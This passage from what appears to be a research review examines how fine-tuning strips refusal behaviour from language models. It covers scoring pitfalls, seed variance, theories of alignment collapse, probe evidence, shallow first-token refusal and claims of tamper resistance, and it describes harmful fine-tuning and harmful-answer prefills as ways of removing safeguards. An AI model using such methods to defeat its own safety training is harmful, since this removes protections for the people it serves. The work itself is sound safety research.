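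These tests measure the best result an attacker can find, which is a poor guide to a typical run. Cao and colleagues found that benign fine-tuning runs differing only in their random seed varied in harmful compliance by a median of 5 percentage points and by as much as 26. The most harmful of 40 runs therefore usually reflects some luck as well as its settings. An attacker with an 8-billion-parameter model can afford to try 40 times and keep the best copy, but the same search on a trillion-parameter model would cost far more.

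In TamperBench, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 on StrongREJECT after fine-tuning on harmless text, but that figure also comes from picking the most harmful fine-tuned copy each time. A developer with no bad intent would pick the copy that did best at the intended task, and its score could be much lower.

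## Studies of how measurement changes the result

The shape and height of a curve of safety against dose can both depend on how researchers score the answers, which requests they use and how many times they repeat the training. The table gives invented results for a model tested on 100 harmful requests at three doses.

| Type of answer | Before fine-tuning | Moderate dose | Heavy dose |
|---|---|---|---|
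| Refusal | 95 | 10 | 0 |
| Harmless answer that is not a refusal | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Incoherent text | 0 | 0 | 60 |

Researchers would conclude that the heavy dose did the most damage if they counted only refusals, but that the moderate dose did if they counted harmful answers. An automated judge that wrongly classifies incoherent text as harmful would give harmful-answer rates of 0, 70 and 90 per cent. Excluding incoherent answers would give 0, 70 and 75 per cent, because 30 of the 40 remaining answers at the heavy dose are harmful.

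### Answers that neither refuse nor help

Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers to harmful requests with their list of refusal phrases and Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier. The two methods gave different results for 9,653 answers (10.6 per cent). In 8,917 of these (92 per cent), the answer contained no refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it safe. In the other 736, the answer contained a refusal phrase but Llama Guard rated it unsafe, as might happen when a model apologises and then helps anyway.

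The disagreement varies with how the model was trained, which makes it harder to correct for. When the researchers trained six models on 100 harmful examples, 7 per cent of the answers contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe. When they froze part of each network during the same training, the figure rose to 30 per cent (535 of 1,800 answers). Only one of those answers was incoherent, and two thirds contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, a model asked to teach cyberbullying replied that it is best to be respectful online.

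In the most extreme case, training could change only the last layer of Qwen2.5-14B. The model then refused 7 to 10 per cent of harmful requests, but Llama Guard rated no more than 3 per cent of its answers unsafe. The choice of measure therefore determines whether the model's safety training looks almost gone or almost intact.

Compliant answers also vary in how harmful they are. Fraser and colleagues measured the toxicity of compliant answers to requests for hate speech. After training on Dolly, Mistral-7B's answers became more toxic on average and more varied. Llama-3.2-1B complied more often after the same training, but the toxicity of its answers changed much less. When asked for insults to use on a relative, the Llama model gave a harmless remark about the economy and the Mistral model wrote a list of abuse, but the compliance grader counted both as fulfilling the request.

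### Incoherent answers that look harmful

Llama Guard can also rate a reply unsafe when the model only lacks the ability to answer properly. This happened with some of the models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues had trained to give one-word or one-letter answers. One replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder, and Llama Guard rated the reply unsafe.

Counting incoherent answers as harmful can produce large errors. After training on ARC's multiple-choice science questions, the most accurate version of Qwen-3-8B improved from 86.4 to 91.0 per cent on the task, while its measured rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8 to 35.8 per cent. Qwen-3-4B's measured rate rose from 27.0 to 48.7 per cent. The researchers' reading of the outputs suggests that much of this increase came from incoherent answers rather than harmful help.

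The same error can make a defence look better than it is. SafeLoRA, which adjusts a model's weight changes after training to preserve its safety training, reduced Qwen-3-4B's apparent rate of unsafe answers to between 4.5 and 5.8 per cent. It also made the answers more coherent, so part of the drop may have come from Llama Guard misjudging fewer one-letter answers.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues use GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of answers, which can flag incoherent ones. If GPT-2 gave every token of an answer a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Ordinary prose scores low because each word is fairly predictable from the words before it, while garbled text and stray letters tend to score high. Among the fine-tuned versions of Qwen-3-4B, those with higher perplexity also tended to have higher harmfulness rates, so the judge may be reacting to incoherence.

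The perplexity check misses some kinds of damage. Text that repeats the same phrase is highly predictable, so its perplexity is low. Lee and colleagues, who measure perplexity with the original model instead of GPT-2 and set a limit of 50, therefore added a stricter check that also requires at least 70 per cent of an answer's three-word sequences to be distinct. This changed none of the refusal rates in their main comparison by more than three percentage points, so repetition was not a serious problem there. Perplexity also can't show whether a fluent answer is correct, so it would probably not have flagged the Qwen3-8B copy in TamperBench that lost most of its MMLU-Pro score.

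Simple rules can catch some of these failures. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, rejects answers that are shorter than 15 characters, highly repetitive or mostly punctuation. These rules would catch "FALSE" but would also reject "I can't help.", which is 13 characters long. The study reports safety only for the answers that pass, but it also reports the share that passed. Without that share, readers could not tell whether a 75 per cent harmfulness rate applied to nearly all of a model's answers or to fewer than half.

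### Changing the judge or the requests

Even coherent answers can be hard to judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels. The answers came from models that researchers had attacked with adversarial prompts or asked repeatedly. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. This test was harder than most because it used only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed most plain refusals, the easy cases to classify. The study did not test fine-tuned models, but it found that a judge's accuracy depends on which model wrote the answers. Fine-tuning changes how a model writes, so a judge's error rate could change with dataset size and training length.

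*When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) recommends adding a second, independently trained judge that checks whether the answer actually carries out the harmful request. Two judges can still make the same mistake, so people also need to check a sample of answers at each dose, especially the highest, where the writing is likely to have changed most.

The choice of test requests can reverse a study's conclusion. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and tested it with several sets of harmful requests. The final model gave far fewer harmful answers than the original on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of risk, but more on a set of 500 requests that the researchers had selected as unambiguously harmful. The trend from one epoch to the next was fairly consistent across the sets, so comparisons between amounts of training may be more reliable than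 comparisons with the original model.

A closed model's provider can affect the result too. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on ordinary data in 2025, it became safer on average, while their open-weight models became less safe. OpenAI's logs showed that the company tested each fine-tuned model against its usage policies before release, and the researchers suspect that it had added other safeguards. The GPT-4o-mini results therefore reflect the whole service as well as the fine-tuning. OpenAI also flagged their account for political campaigning, probably because of the test requests, so the researchers dropped ten of the 440 requests partway through.

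### Random variation between runs

A model can give different answers to the same request. Its temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses each token, and at zero it always takes the most probable one. Fraser and colleagues ran a safety test five times on each model at a temperature of 0.7, and the scores generally varied more between runs for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One Llama model refused a request for racist abuse on one attempt and complied on another.

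Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 made the fine-tuned Llama models more compliant on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral models. Even for Llama, the results from the five random seeds overlapped so much that training only one model at each setting could have led to the opposite conclusion. The nine-point gap between two of the Llama runs on Dolly reflects both differences in training and random variation in the answers.

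Cao and colleagues always took the most probable token, which removed variation from sampling, so the differences between their seeds come from training. The median gap was 5 percentage points. The largest was 26, for Qwen3-14B trained on Code-Alpaca, which complied with 10.1, 13.2 and 35.8 per cent of requests across three seeds. With only one of those seeds, a researcher could have reported either a modest or a serious loss of refusal.

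Three seeds are enough to show a gap like this but not to estimate the average well. The mean of those three results is 19.7 per cent, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval extends 35 points on either side. The interval includes impossible negative rates, and three results this different are a poor guide to the next run. Where seeds differ by only a few points, three may be enough to detect a large effect of dose.

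### What fifty test requests can show

Small sets of test requests add another source of error. Lee and colleagues, for example, used 50 requests in several of their comparisons. Suppose a fine-tuned model refuses five of 50 harmful requests, or 10 per cent. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval is

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 50)

or 1.7 to 18.3 per cent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, show that this method gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian alternative. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

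(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

If a model refuses 5 of 50 requests, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for its refusal rate runs from 4.3 to 21.4 per cent, so the true rate could be less than half the observed one or more than double it. The choice of interval matters most when a model refuses nothing, as often happens at the end of a dose curve. With no refusals in 50 requests, the usual normal-approximation interval has zero width, which implies certainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 7.1 per cent.

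Fifty requests are plenty to show that refusal has fallen from 95 to 10 per cent. They are much less useful for comparing two doses after most of the refusal has gone. If the second dose is tested on a different set of 50 requests, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/50 + p₂(1 − p₂)/50)

If the observed refusal rate is 10 per cent at the first dose, it must be at least 26 per cent at the second for the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference to exclude zero. Even then, the true difference could be much smaller or larger than 16 points. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference, the true rate at the second dose would have to be about 33 per cent. Detecting a difference between true rates of 10 and 15 per cent with the same probability would take nearly 700 requests at each dose.

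As with capability tests, using the same requests at both doses can make a difference much easier to detect. Suppose the second model refuses the same five requests as the first and six more, for a total of 11. If the two models were equally likely to refuse, the chance of all six changes going in the same direction would be 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3 per cent. This is reasonable evidence that the two models differ, even though their refusal rates are only 12 points apart. However, it is not evidence that the dose caused the difference, because another seed might have changed the result by as much. Testing more requests would measure each model more precisely, but measuring how much models trained at the same dose differ requires more training runs.

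### What a dose study should report

A credible study of dataset size or training length should report both refusal and harmfulness, because a model can stop refusing without giving harmful help. At each dataset size and training length, it should also report the share of coherent answers and measure general capability, so that readers can tell whether the model has regained safety or been damaged. It should train with several seeds at each setting and report every result as well as the average. Readers also need the number of test requests, the judge and the temperature to interpret small differences.

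The table compares four studies against the main requirements.

| Study | Refusal and harmfulness | Coherence | Seeds | General capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Both at 100 examples | Perplexity and repetition | Three | No general benchmark |
| Vishnubhotla and colleagues | Harmfulness throughout, compliance in some comparisons | Perplexity | Variation over LoRA settings, not seeds | Accuracy on the training task only |
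| Fraser and colleagues | Compliance throughout, toxicity for hate speech only | Not measured | Five | Not measured |
| Cao and colleagues | Compliance, with refusals and harmless deflections labelled separately | Separate label for incoherent answers | Three for final models, one for earlier checkpoints | Not measured |

None of the four studies meets every requirement, and they most often fall short in measuring general capability. Lee and colleagues come closest to meeting the requirements for safety measurements. The TamperBench experiments and Yang and colleagues' 2023 study used general benchmarks, but not across a controlled series of doses.

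## Theory and internal measurements of why little training is enough

Safety training may add refusal through a fairly small change to a model that already has its knowledge and skills, and a small change can be easy to reverse. Researchers have tried to derive mathematically how quickly refusal should disappear, but the derivations rest on strong assumptions and fit the published curves only loosely. Measurements inside fine-tuned models are more informative. After a model stops refusing, its internal representations of harmful and harmless requests still differ, but at the point where it begins to answer, they differ less than they did before fine-tuning.

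### Deriving a fourth-power law

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, tried to explain why ordinary data, which have nothing to do with refusal, can weaken it. They start from a set of requests with ideal answers, such as harmful requests paired with refusals, and assume that the original model already gives those answers exactly the right probabilities. The loss of safety is the fall in the average log-probability of the ideal answers. Under that assumption it equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

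Δu = average over requests x of Σ p*(y | x) log [p*(y | x) ÷ p(y | x)]

Here p* is the original model's probability for answer y, p is the fine-tuned model's, and the sum runs over all possible answers. Suppose a model could only refuse, with probability 0.99, or comply, with probability 0.01. If fine-tuning changed these to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence would be about 0.07.

The divergence is zero at the original weights and can't be negative, so the original weights are the bottom of a valley. The slope there is zero, and what matters for a small change is how steeply the sides curve upwards:

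Δu ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

Δθ is the change in the weights. F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how sensitive the answer probabilities are to movement in each direction. A direction is a combination of changes to many weights. Moving a distance s in a direction with sensitivity λ produces a loss of ½λs², so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. Springer and colleagues assume the sensitivity is large in only a few directions.

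That assumption alone doesn't explain why benign fine-tuning weakens refusal. In a model with n weights and d sensitive directions, a move in a random direction has on average only d/n of its squared length in the sensitive ones. For seven billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that is about one part in seven million. Refusal should therefore be safe if benign fine-tuning updates behaved like random moves, so they can't.

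The proposed explanation is that training follows a curved path. Springer and colleagues treat it as a continuous process in which the weights always move against the gradient g of the fine-tuning loss. In simple gradient descent, the training time t is roughly the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. For small t, the weights have moved by

θ(t) − θ* = −t g + ½t² H g + smaller terms

where θ* is the original weights and H describes how the gradient itself changes as the weights move. The first term is a straight line. Springer and colleagues assume that this line almost entirely avoids the sensitive directions, but that the second term, the bend, does not. If γ is the strength of the bend in those directions, weighted by their sensitivity, the displacement that matters grows as ½γt². Putting this into the formula for the loss gives

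Δu ≥ ½ × (½γt²)² = γ²t⁴ ÷ 8, approximately

The loss grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies this lower bound by 16.

### Limits of the derivation

The loss grows as the fourth power of training time t only when the training data do not directly push the weights along the sensitive directions. If they do, the straight-line term already moves the weights in those directions. The displacement then grows in proportion to t and the loss as t², so doubling the training time multiplies the loss by four. Springer and colleagues mention this case but set it aside as the simpler one. It probably describes harmful fine-tuning, where every example trains against refusal.

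A smaller exponent means a faster start. If two runs did equal damage at t = 1, then at t = 0.1 the direct run would have done a hundredth of that damage and the indirect run a ten-thousandth. This fits the finding that harmful data remove refusal much sooner than ordinary data. It fits less well with Springer and colleagues' use of the law to explain why refusal can collapse within a few steps, because a fourth power starts slowly and then rises steeply.

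The bound also holds only for an early period of unspecified length. Some direct overlap, ε, will usually remain, and the bend has a larger effect than this overlap only once t exceeds about 2ε/γ. If the early period ends before then, the law never applies.

The proof also has a gap. It subtracts an error term of order t³, which can be larger than t⁴ when t is small (at t = 0.1, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001). The exponent may still be right if the starting gradient has no first-order effect on the probabilities of the ideal answers. The t² term then vanishes. The t³ term must vanish too, because otherwise the divergence would become negative in one direction along the path from the original weights, which is impossible. The first term that can remain is therefore t⁴. Real training data are unlikely to meet the condition on the gradient exactly.

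Finally, the theory concerns log-probability, and refusal rates can change quite differently. Suppose a model has only two possible openings, a refusal and an agreement, and always chooses the more probable one. If the probability of refusing falls from 0.99 to 0.60, the log-probability falls by 0.50 and the model still refuses every time. A further fall to 0.45 lowers the log-probability by only 0.29, but the model now complies every time.

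### Comparing the law with experiments

Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory but not the exponent. They estimated F from 100 safe answers and found, as they had assumed, that a few directions dominate. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated how far the final weight changes from each run extended into the sensitive directions. An automated judge graded the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale of 1 to 5.

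With full fine-tuning, this overlap score mostly separated the datasets that did serious damage from those that did not. Llama's average harmfulness grade was 1.11 before training, 1.38 to 1.77 after training on three ordinary datasets, and 3.65 to 4.51 after training on the other four. One exception was a set of 100 Alpaca examples that earlier researchers had picked because their gradients resembled those of harmful data. It raised the grade to 3.70, but its overlap score did not clearly stand out. Two of the other damaging datasets were not benign, since they contained bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

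With LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Llama's grade was 1.10 after LoRA training on two of the ordinary datasets, so it did not rise. This counts against the paper's broader claim that degradation is unavoidable, but it does not contradict the theorem, which applies only when its conditions hold.

All these measurements use the weights at the end of training, so they can help assess the formula ½ΔθᵀFΔθ but not how the loss grows with time. Calculating the bend γ required too much computation. To test the exponent, researchers could train at a constant learning rate, save many early checkpoints, and plot the loss against training time on log-log axes. A slope near four would support the law, while a slope near two would suggest direct overlap.

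Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, come closer to testing whether direct overlap is necessary. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful data. The model then gave unsafe answers to 52.7 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 76.2 per cent after training on 100 random examples. Most of the damage remained, as would be expected if training can reach the sensitive directions indirectly, although the least similar examples may still overlap with those directions.

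The share of harmful answers cannot exceed 100 per cent, so published curves cannot follow any power law for long. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) measured an unusually early part of the curve. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 per cent before training to 22.4 per cent after two steps, 76.4 per cent after four and 87.9 per cent after six. The table compares this rise with two power laws that match the result at two steps.

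| Gradient steps | Measured rise | If proportional to t² | If proportional to t⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.9 points | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| 4 | 74.9 points | 83.6 | 334 |
| 6 | 86.4 points | 188 | 1,693 |

Between two and four steps, the rise grew by a factor of 3.6, close to the factor of four that direct overlap would give. This match is weak evidence because it rests on a single pair of points, and especially because the theory predicts log-probabilities. After four steps, the curve flattens.

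Cao and colleagues' intermediate checkpoints show no fourth-power growth for benign fine-tuning either. Between 25 and 200 steps, an eightfold increase in training, the typical rise in harmful compliance grew from 9 to 22 points, or about 2.4-fold. Fourth-power growth would have multiplied it by 8⁴ = 4,096. The rise ended far below the 100-point ceiling, so the ceiling cannot be the only reason growth was so slow. If these runs had a fourth-power phase, it must have ended within the first few dozen steps.

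In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) derive an upper limit on how much safety fine-tuning can remove. If the weights stay within a distance r of the original, the additional loss of safety is at most L × r, whatever the training data or the path the weights take. Here L is the safety measure's greatest sensitivity to weight changes within that distance. L could be very large if the measure is very sensitive in a few directions, and the limit would then allow safety to collapse even over a short distance. In their experiments, keeping the weights closer to the original preserved more of the earlier training but made the model worse at learning its new task. The experiments used ordinary instructions in place of safety data, so they did not measure refusal.

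### The relative size of the training datasets

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that safety training is fragile because it uses so little data. Their argument relies on the link between prediction and compression. A model that gives a text probability p can be used to encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so better prediction means a shorter file. They treat a language model as a program with limited capacity that compresses its pretraining data, its alignment data (the data used to shape its behaviour afterwards) and some new fine-tuning data.

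When the amount of new data grows, the model compresses both older datasets less well. Ji and colleagues derive that the deterioration is inversely proportional to the size of each dataset, up to a constant factor:

change for alignment data ÷ change for pretraining data ≈ size of pretraining data ÷ size of alignment data

If the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the alignment data, the model's fit to the alignment data deteriorates about 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, with the smaller dataset as the weaker spring. The same force pulls on both springs, so the weaker one stretches further.

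The derivation assumes that the datasets are separate and follow a particular kind of distribution, and that the new dataset is much smaller than the alignment data. It also assumes that the model fits all three datasets at once. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model trains only on the new data and nothing keeps it close to the old data, so the formula is more useful as an analogy than for predicting results.

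In experiments by Ji and colleagues, performance on the aligned behaviour fell quickly and then more slowly as the model returned towards its pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. Most published dose curves are closer to this steep start and plateau than to the slow start of a fourth-power law.

But dataset size is only part of the explanation. A few harmful examples can weaken refusal more than tens of thousands of ordinary ones, so the content of the new data matters far more than the formula implies. Models also learn to follow instructions and hold a conversation from comparatively little data, in the same stage of training as refusal, and the formula doesn't explain why those abilities would last longer than refusal.

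### What the models can still distinguish

A model that has stopped refusing might no longer internally distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them but answer anyway. Refusal rates are the same in both cases, so researchers have to look at the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token and passes to the next layer.

Lee and colleagues did this with linear probes, which multiply each number in a hidden state by a fixed weight and add up the results to give a score. They chose the weights on the original model so that harmful requests scored higher than harmless ones, then applied the same probe to the model after harmful fine-tuning. They report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

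After training on 100 harmful examples, the AUROC ranged from 0.750 to 0.995 across six models, four layers in each, and three random seeds. In 67 of these 72 cases, it exceeded that of a simple classifier that used only which words the request contained (0.834 to 0.846). So harmful requests still mostly ranked above harmless ones in models that refused almost nothing.

However, the original cut-off between the two groups no longer worked. In 49 of the 72 cases, it sorted at most 60 per cent of requests correctly, when guessing would have sorted 50 per cent. Fine-tuning had shifted the scores of both groups together, so their order stayed the same but the cut-off was no longer in the right place to separate them.

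The distinction between harmful and harmless requests that survives fine-tuning apparently comes mostly from pretraining rather than safety training. Lee and colleagues also trained probes on three base models that had never had safety training, and these separated the same requests almost as well, with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the safety-trained versions. The probes show that fine-tuning has not erased the models' knowledge of this distinction, but this doesn't mean that the habit of refusing also survives.

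A second experiment tested whether the fine-tuned model could still refuse. Lee and colleagues ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and replaced the hidden states at one layer of the fine-tuned model with those of the original. For Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, replacing them at layer 12 of 32 raised the refusal rate to at most 5 per cent, while replacing them at layer 15 raised it to between 77 and 91 per cent, close to the original rate. Hidden states from a harmless request did not have this effect. The later layers could therefore still produce a refusal when given the original model's hidden states for the harmful request, even though fine-tuning had changed those layers too.

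In all six models, refusal also returned at a deeper layer after 100 examples than after the smallest number that had removed refusal. For Llama, this layer moved from about 38 per cent of the way through the network after five examples to 53 per cent after 100. On average, the layer did not move any deeper between 50 and 100 examples, so the internal change seems to level off along with the refusal rate.

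### Where the distinction shrinks

Cao and colleagues applied frozen probes to their 138 models after benign fine-tuning, at two points in the text. The first was the last token of the user's request. The second was the last of the standard tokens that chat software adds after the request to mark the start of the model's turn, where the model predicts the first token of its answer.

The main measure of separation is the distance between the average scores of harmful and harmless requests, divided by the spread of the scores. The table gives this separation as a share of its value in the original model, and groups the fine-tuned models by whether their harmful compliance had risen by at least 10 points.

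| Probe and test requests | Where it is read | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness, main requests | End of request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Harmfulness, main requests | Start of answer | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Harmfulness, requests from other sources | End of request | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Harmfulness, requests from other sources | Start of answer | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Length of request | Start of answer | 0.58 | 0.72 |

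On the main requests, the internal separation between harmful and harmless requests was intact at the end of the request in every model, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. At the start of the answer, the separation had shrunk by more than half in the models with weakened refusal, because harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side. The more a model's harmful compliance had risen, the less separation remained (a rank correlation of −0.87). Within a single model, the harmful requests it complied with had moved further than those it still refused.

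Some of this change is not specific to safety, because a probe for the length of the request also lost separation at the start of the answer. The results on the main requests were near-perfect partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections. On requests from other sources, separation at the end of the request weakened somewhat, but much less than at the start of the answer.

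The timing helps to explain why so little training is enough. In the runs that ended with weakened refusal, the separation at the start of the answer had fallen to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 steps, close to its final value of 0.45, while harmful compliance had made less than half of its eventual rise. So most of the internal change came before most of the change in behaviour, as one would expect if a model keeps refusing until its internal state crosses some threshold. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the shrinking separation causes the loss of refusal, because some other change could cause both.

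### Whether the damage is in the last layers

Guo and colleagues argue that benign fine-tuning disrupts refusal mainly in the last layers, where the model turns its internal states into words. They call this a failure of routing because the model still represents the harmful request, but that representation no longer leads to a refusal.

Part of their evidence comes from the Fisher matrix. On the original Llama model, the strongest direction in each weight matrix accounted for 49 per cent of the sensitivity they measured for refusals, compared with 27 per cent for answers to science questions. They then took a version with extra safety training and fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. In the last layer's final feed-forward matrix, the greatest sensitivity for refusals rose 11.2-fold. In a similar test on a model trained to answer science questions, the corresponding sensitivity rose 1.2-fold.

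This increase might be as much a result of losing refusal as a cause of it. Guo and colleagues calculated the sensitivity from the gradients of refusals, and the gradient for a token is small when the model gives that token a probability near 1. As refusals become less likely, their gradients grow. The same effect may explain why extra safety training had reduced the sensitivity by a factor of about 100 in most layers. That reduction also fits poorly with the theory of Springer and colleagues, who assume that safety-trained models are highly sensitive in a few directions from the start.

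Like Lee and colleagues, Guo and colleagues replaced hidden states, but only at the position where the answer begins. Replacing the last layer's state restored 96.9 per cent of the refusal margin, the gap between the model's scores for its most likely refusal word and its most likely compliant word. The model does little after the last layer except convert the state into a choice of word, so this replacement should restore nearly all of the margin wherever the damage arose, and the result does not identify the last layer as the source.

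The change appeared at earlier layers in other measurements. Cao and colleagues saw the shrinking separation by halfway through the network in five of their eight models. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on harmful fine-tuning, replacing the states at a middle layer was enough for several models, but for Yi-1.5-9B the layer had to be about 80 per cent of the way through. An earlier layer may have been enough because they replaced the states for the whole prompt and every later token.

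When Lee and colleagues froze Llama's first 18 layers and repeated the training, refusal still collapsed, and the layer at which they could restore it moved from 15 to 27 or 28. Fine-tuning can evidently remove refusal in more than one way, so there may be no fixed place in the model where the removal happens.

### The first few tokens of an answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat started 96.1 per cent of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They also compared the model with its base version, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. The two differed most in the first few tokens and much less afterwards, so safety training had mainly changed how the model starts its answers.

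The first few words of a model's answer can determine whether the rest is harmful. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of requests. Making its answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced this to 2.1 per cent, because text that opens with a refusal normally continues as one. When the safety-trained version's answers were made to begin with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued with harmful content 42.1 per cent of the time.

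A few gradient steps can have a large effect because the gradient is larger for target tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Measured with respect to the model's raw score for the token, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 therefore produces a gradient about ten times as large as one with a probability of 0.9. A safety-trained model assigns very low probability to the opening of a harmful answer, but much higher probability to the rest once that opening is in place. Training on harmful answers therefore produces the largest gradients at the first few tokens, where the model would otherwise begin a refusal.

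Qi, Panda and colleagues tested this by using a training objective that strongly limited changes to the first five tokens of each answer and only weakly limited changes to later ones. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent after standard training. For Gemma-1.1-7B-IT, the figures were 1.9 and 81.6 per cent. This is good evidence that harmful fine-tuning removes refusal in large part by changing how answers begin.

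The same protection reduced the damage from training on ordinary data. After Llama was trained to summarise conversations, 3.2 per cent of its answers were harmful with the protection, compared with 23.4 per cent under standard training. The protection barely affected the quality of the summaries, but it lowered accuracy on arithmetic from 41.7 to 37.4 per cent.

Guo and colleagues found something similar after benign fine-tuning. Starting answers with a fixed refusal phrase cut unsafe answers from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent in a Llama model with extensive extra safety training, without changing its weights. It worked less well in a model with less of that training, where 34.9 per cent of answers were still unsafe, so the way an answer begins does not always determine whether it is safe.

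Extending safety training beyond the opening of a response does not solve the problem either. Qi, Panda and colleagues taught Llama to return to a refusal after a harmful start, which cut the success rate of the five-token prompt from 42.1 to 2.8 per cent, but the model was still vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning.

### Why refusal can fall before capability

These findings are reasonably consistent for harmful fine-tuning. Pretraining gives a model the knowledge to answer a harmful request and most of its ability to recognise one. Safety training teaches the model to refuse the requests it recognises as harmful, largely by changing the opening words of its response. A few examples are enough to change that opening, and the model can then write the rest of the answer using abilities that the training has barely changed.

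Refusals may be easier to remove than knowledge because they have so much in common. One general shift towards compliance can change the response to nearly every harmful request, but no single shift would turn right answers into wrong ones across law, physics and history. The rank-one edit by Arditi and colleagues supports this view, because it removed nearly all refusal with little effect on how well the model predicted other text. The fact that a refusal depends on a few tokens does not fully explain the difference, because the answer to an MMLU question is often a single letter.

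The mathematical theories add less to the explanation. Springer and colleagues' argument applies to any skill a model has learned well, including medical knowledge or arithmetic, so by itself it does not imply that a model should lose refusal before other skills. For that to happen, refusal would need to have more sensitive directions than other skills, or training would have to bend more strongly towards those directions. Guo and colleagues' measurements suggest this, but they can't separate a cause of the collapse from its effects.

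Benign fine-tuning is harder to explain, and it sometimes reduces capability too. When Guo and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs, or about 25 steps, its unsafe answers rose from 6.2 to 75.4 per cent and its MMLU score fell by a fifth, from 68.6 to 55.0. The same training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's unsafe answers from 7.3 to 63.6 per cent and lowered its MMLU score by 6 per cent. With LoRA, 100 examples barely changed Llama's refusals or MMLU score, but 5,000 examples raised its unsafe answers to 44.8 per cent and lowered its MMLU score by 5 per cent.

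Refusal changed more than MMLU in each of the runs that did serious damage, but the loss of capability ranged from 5 to 20 per cent. The internal evidence explains why someone can remove refusal while losing little capability. It does not imply that every run that removes refusal will have a small loss, and none of these theories can yet predict how much capability a model will lose for a given dataset and training length.

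## Tests of how much training a safeguard withstands

Developers can try to make refusal harder to remove before they release a model's weights. They usually state the result as an amount of training, such as the number of harmful examples or gradient steps after which the model still refuses. Some have claimed resistance to thousands of steps, but outside testers have confirmed several hundred at most. Most of the defences tested so far withstand only small amounts of training, and some remove much of the model's general ability before anyone attacks it.

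### What a resistance figure means

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) compare claims that a safeguard withstands fine-tuning to the ratings of safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim that a model resists 1,000 steps of fine-tuning is like a rating that gives the time but not the tools, unless it also specifies the data, the learning rate and which weights the attacker may change.

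Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that papers on defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. They know of no defence that outside testers have confirmed to withstand more than several hundred training steps, and leading methods have repeatedly failed within dozens. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), Casper put the limit lower, at a few dozen steps or perhaps a couple of hundred.

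Part of this gap could arise because some claims count training examples while the confirmed results count steps. In batches of 32, one pass over 10,000 examples takes about 313 steps, so a claim of 10,000 examples and a confirmed result of several hundred steps could describe the same amount of training. But some developers made their claims in steps, and those claims have not held up either.

Neither unit measures how much time or money an attack takes. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether collecting the training data would take an attacker longer than the training.

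### Why repeated tests gave different answers

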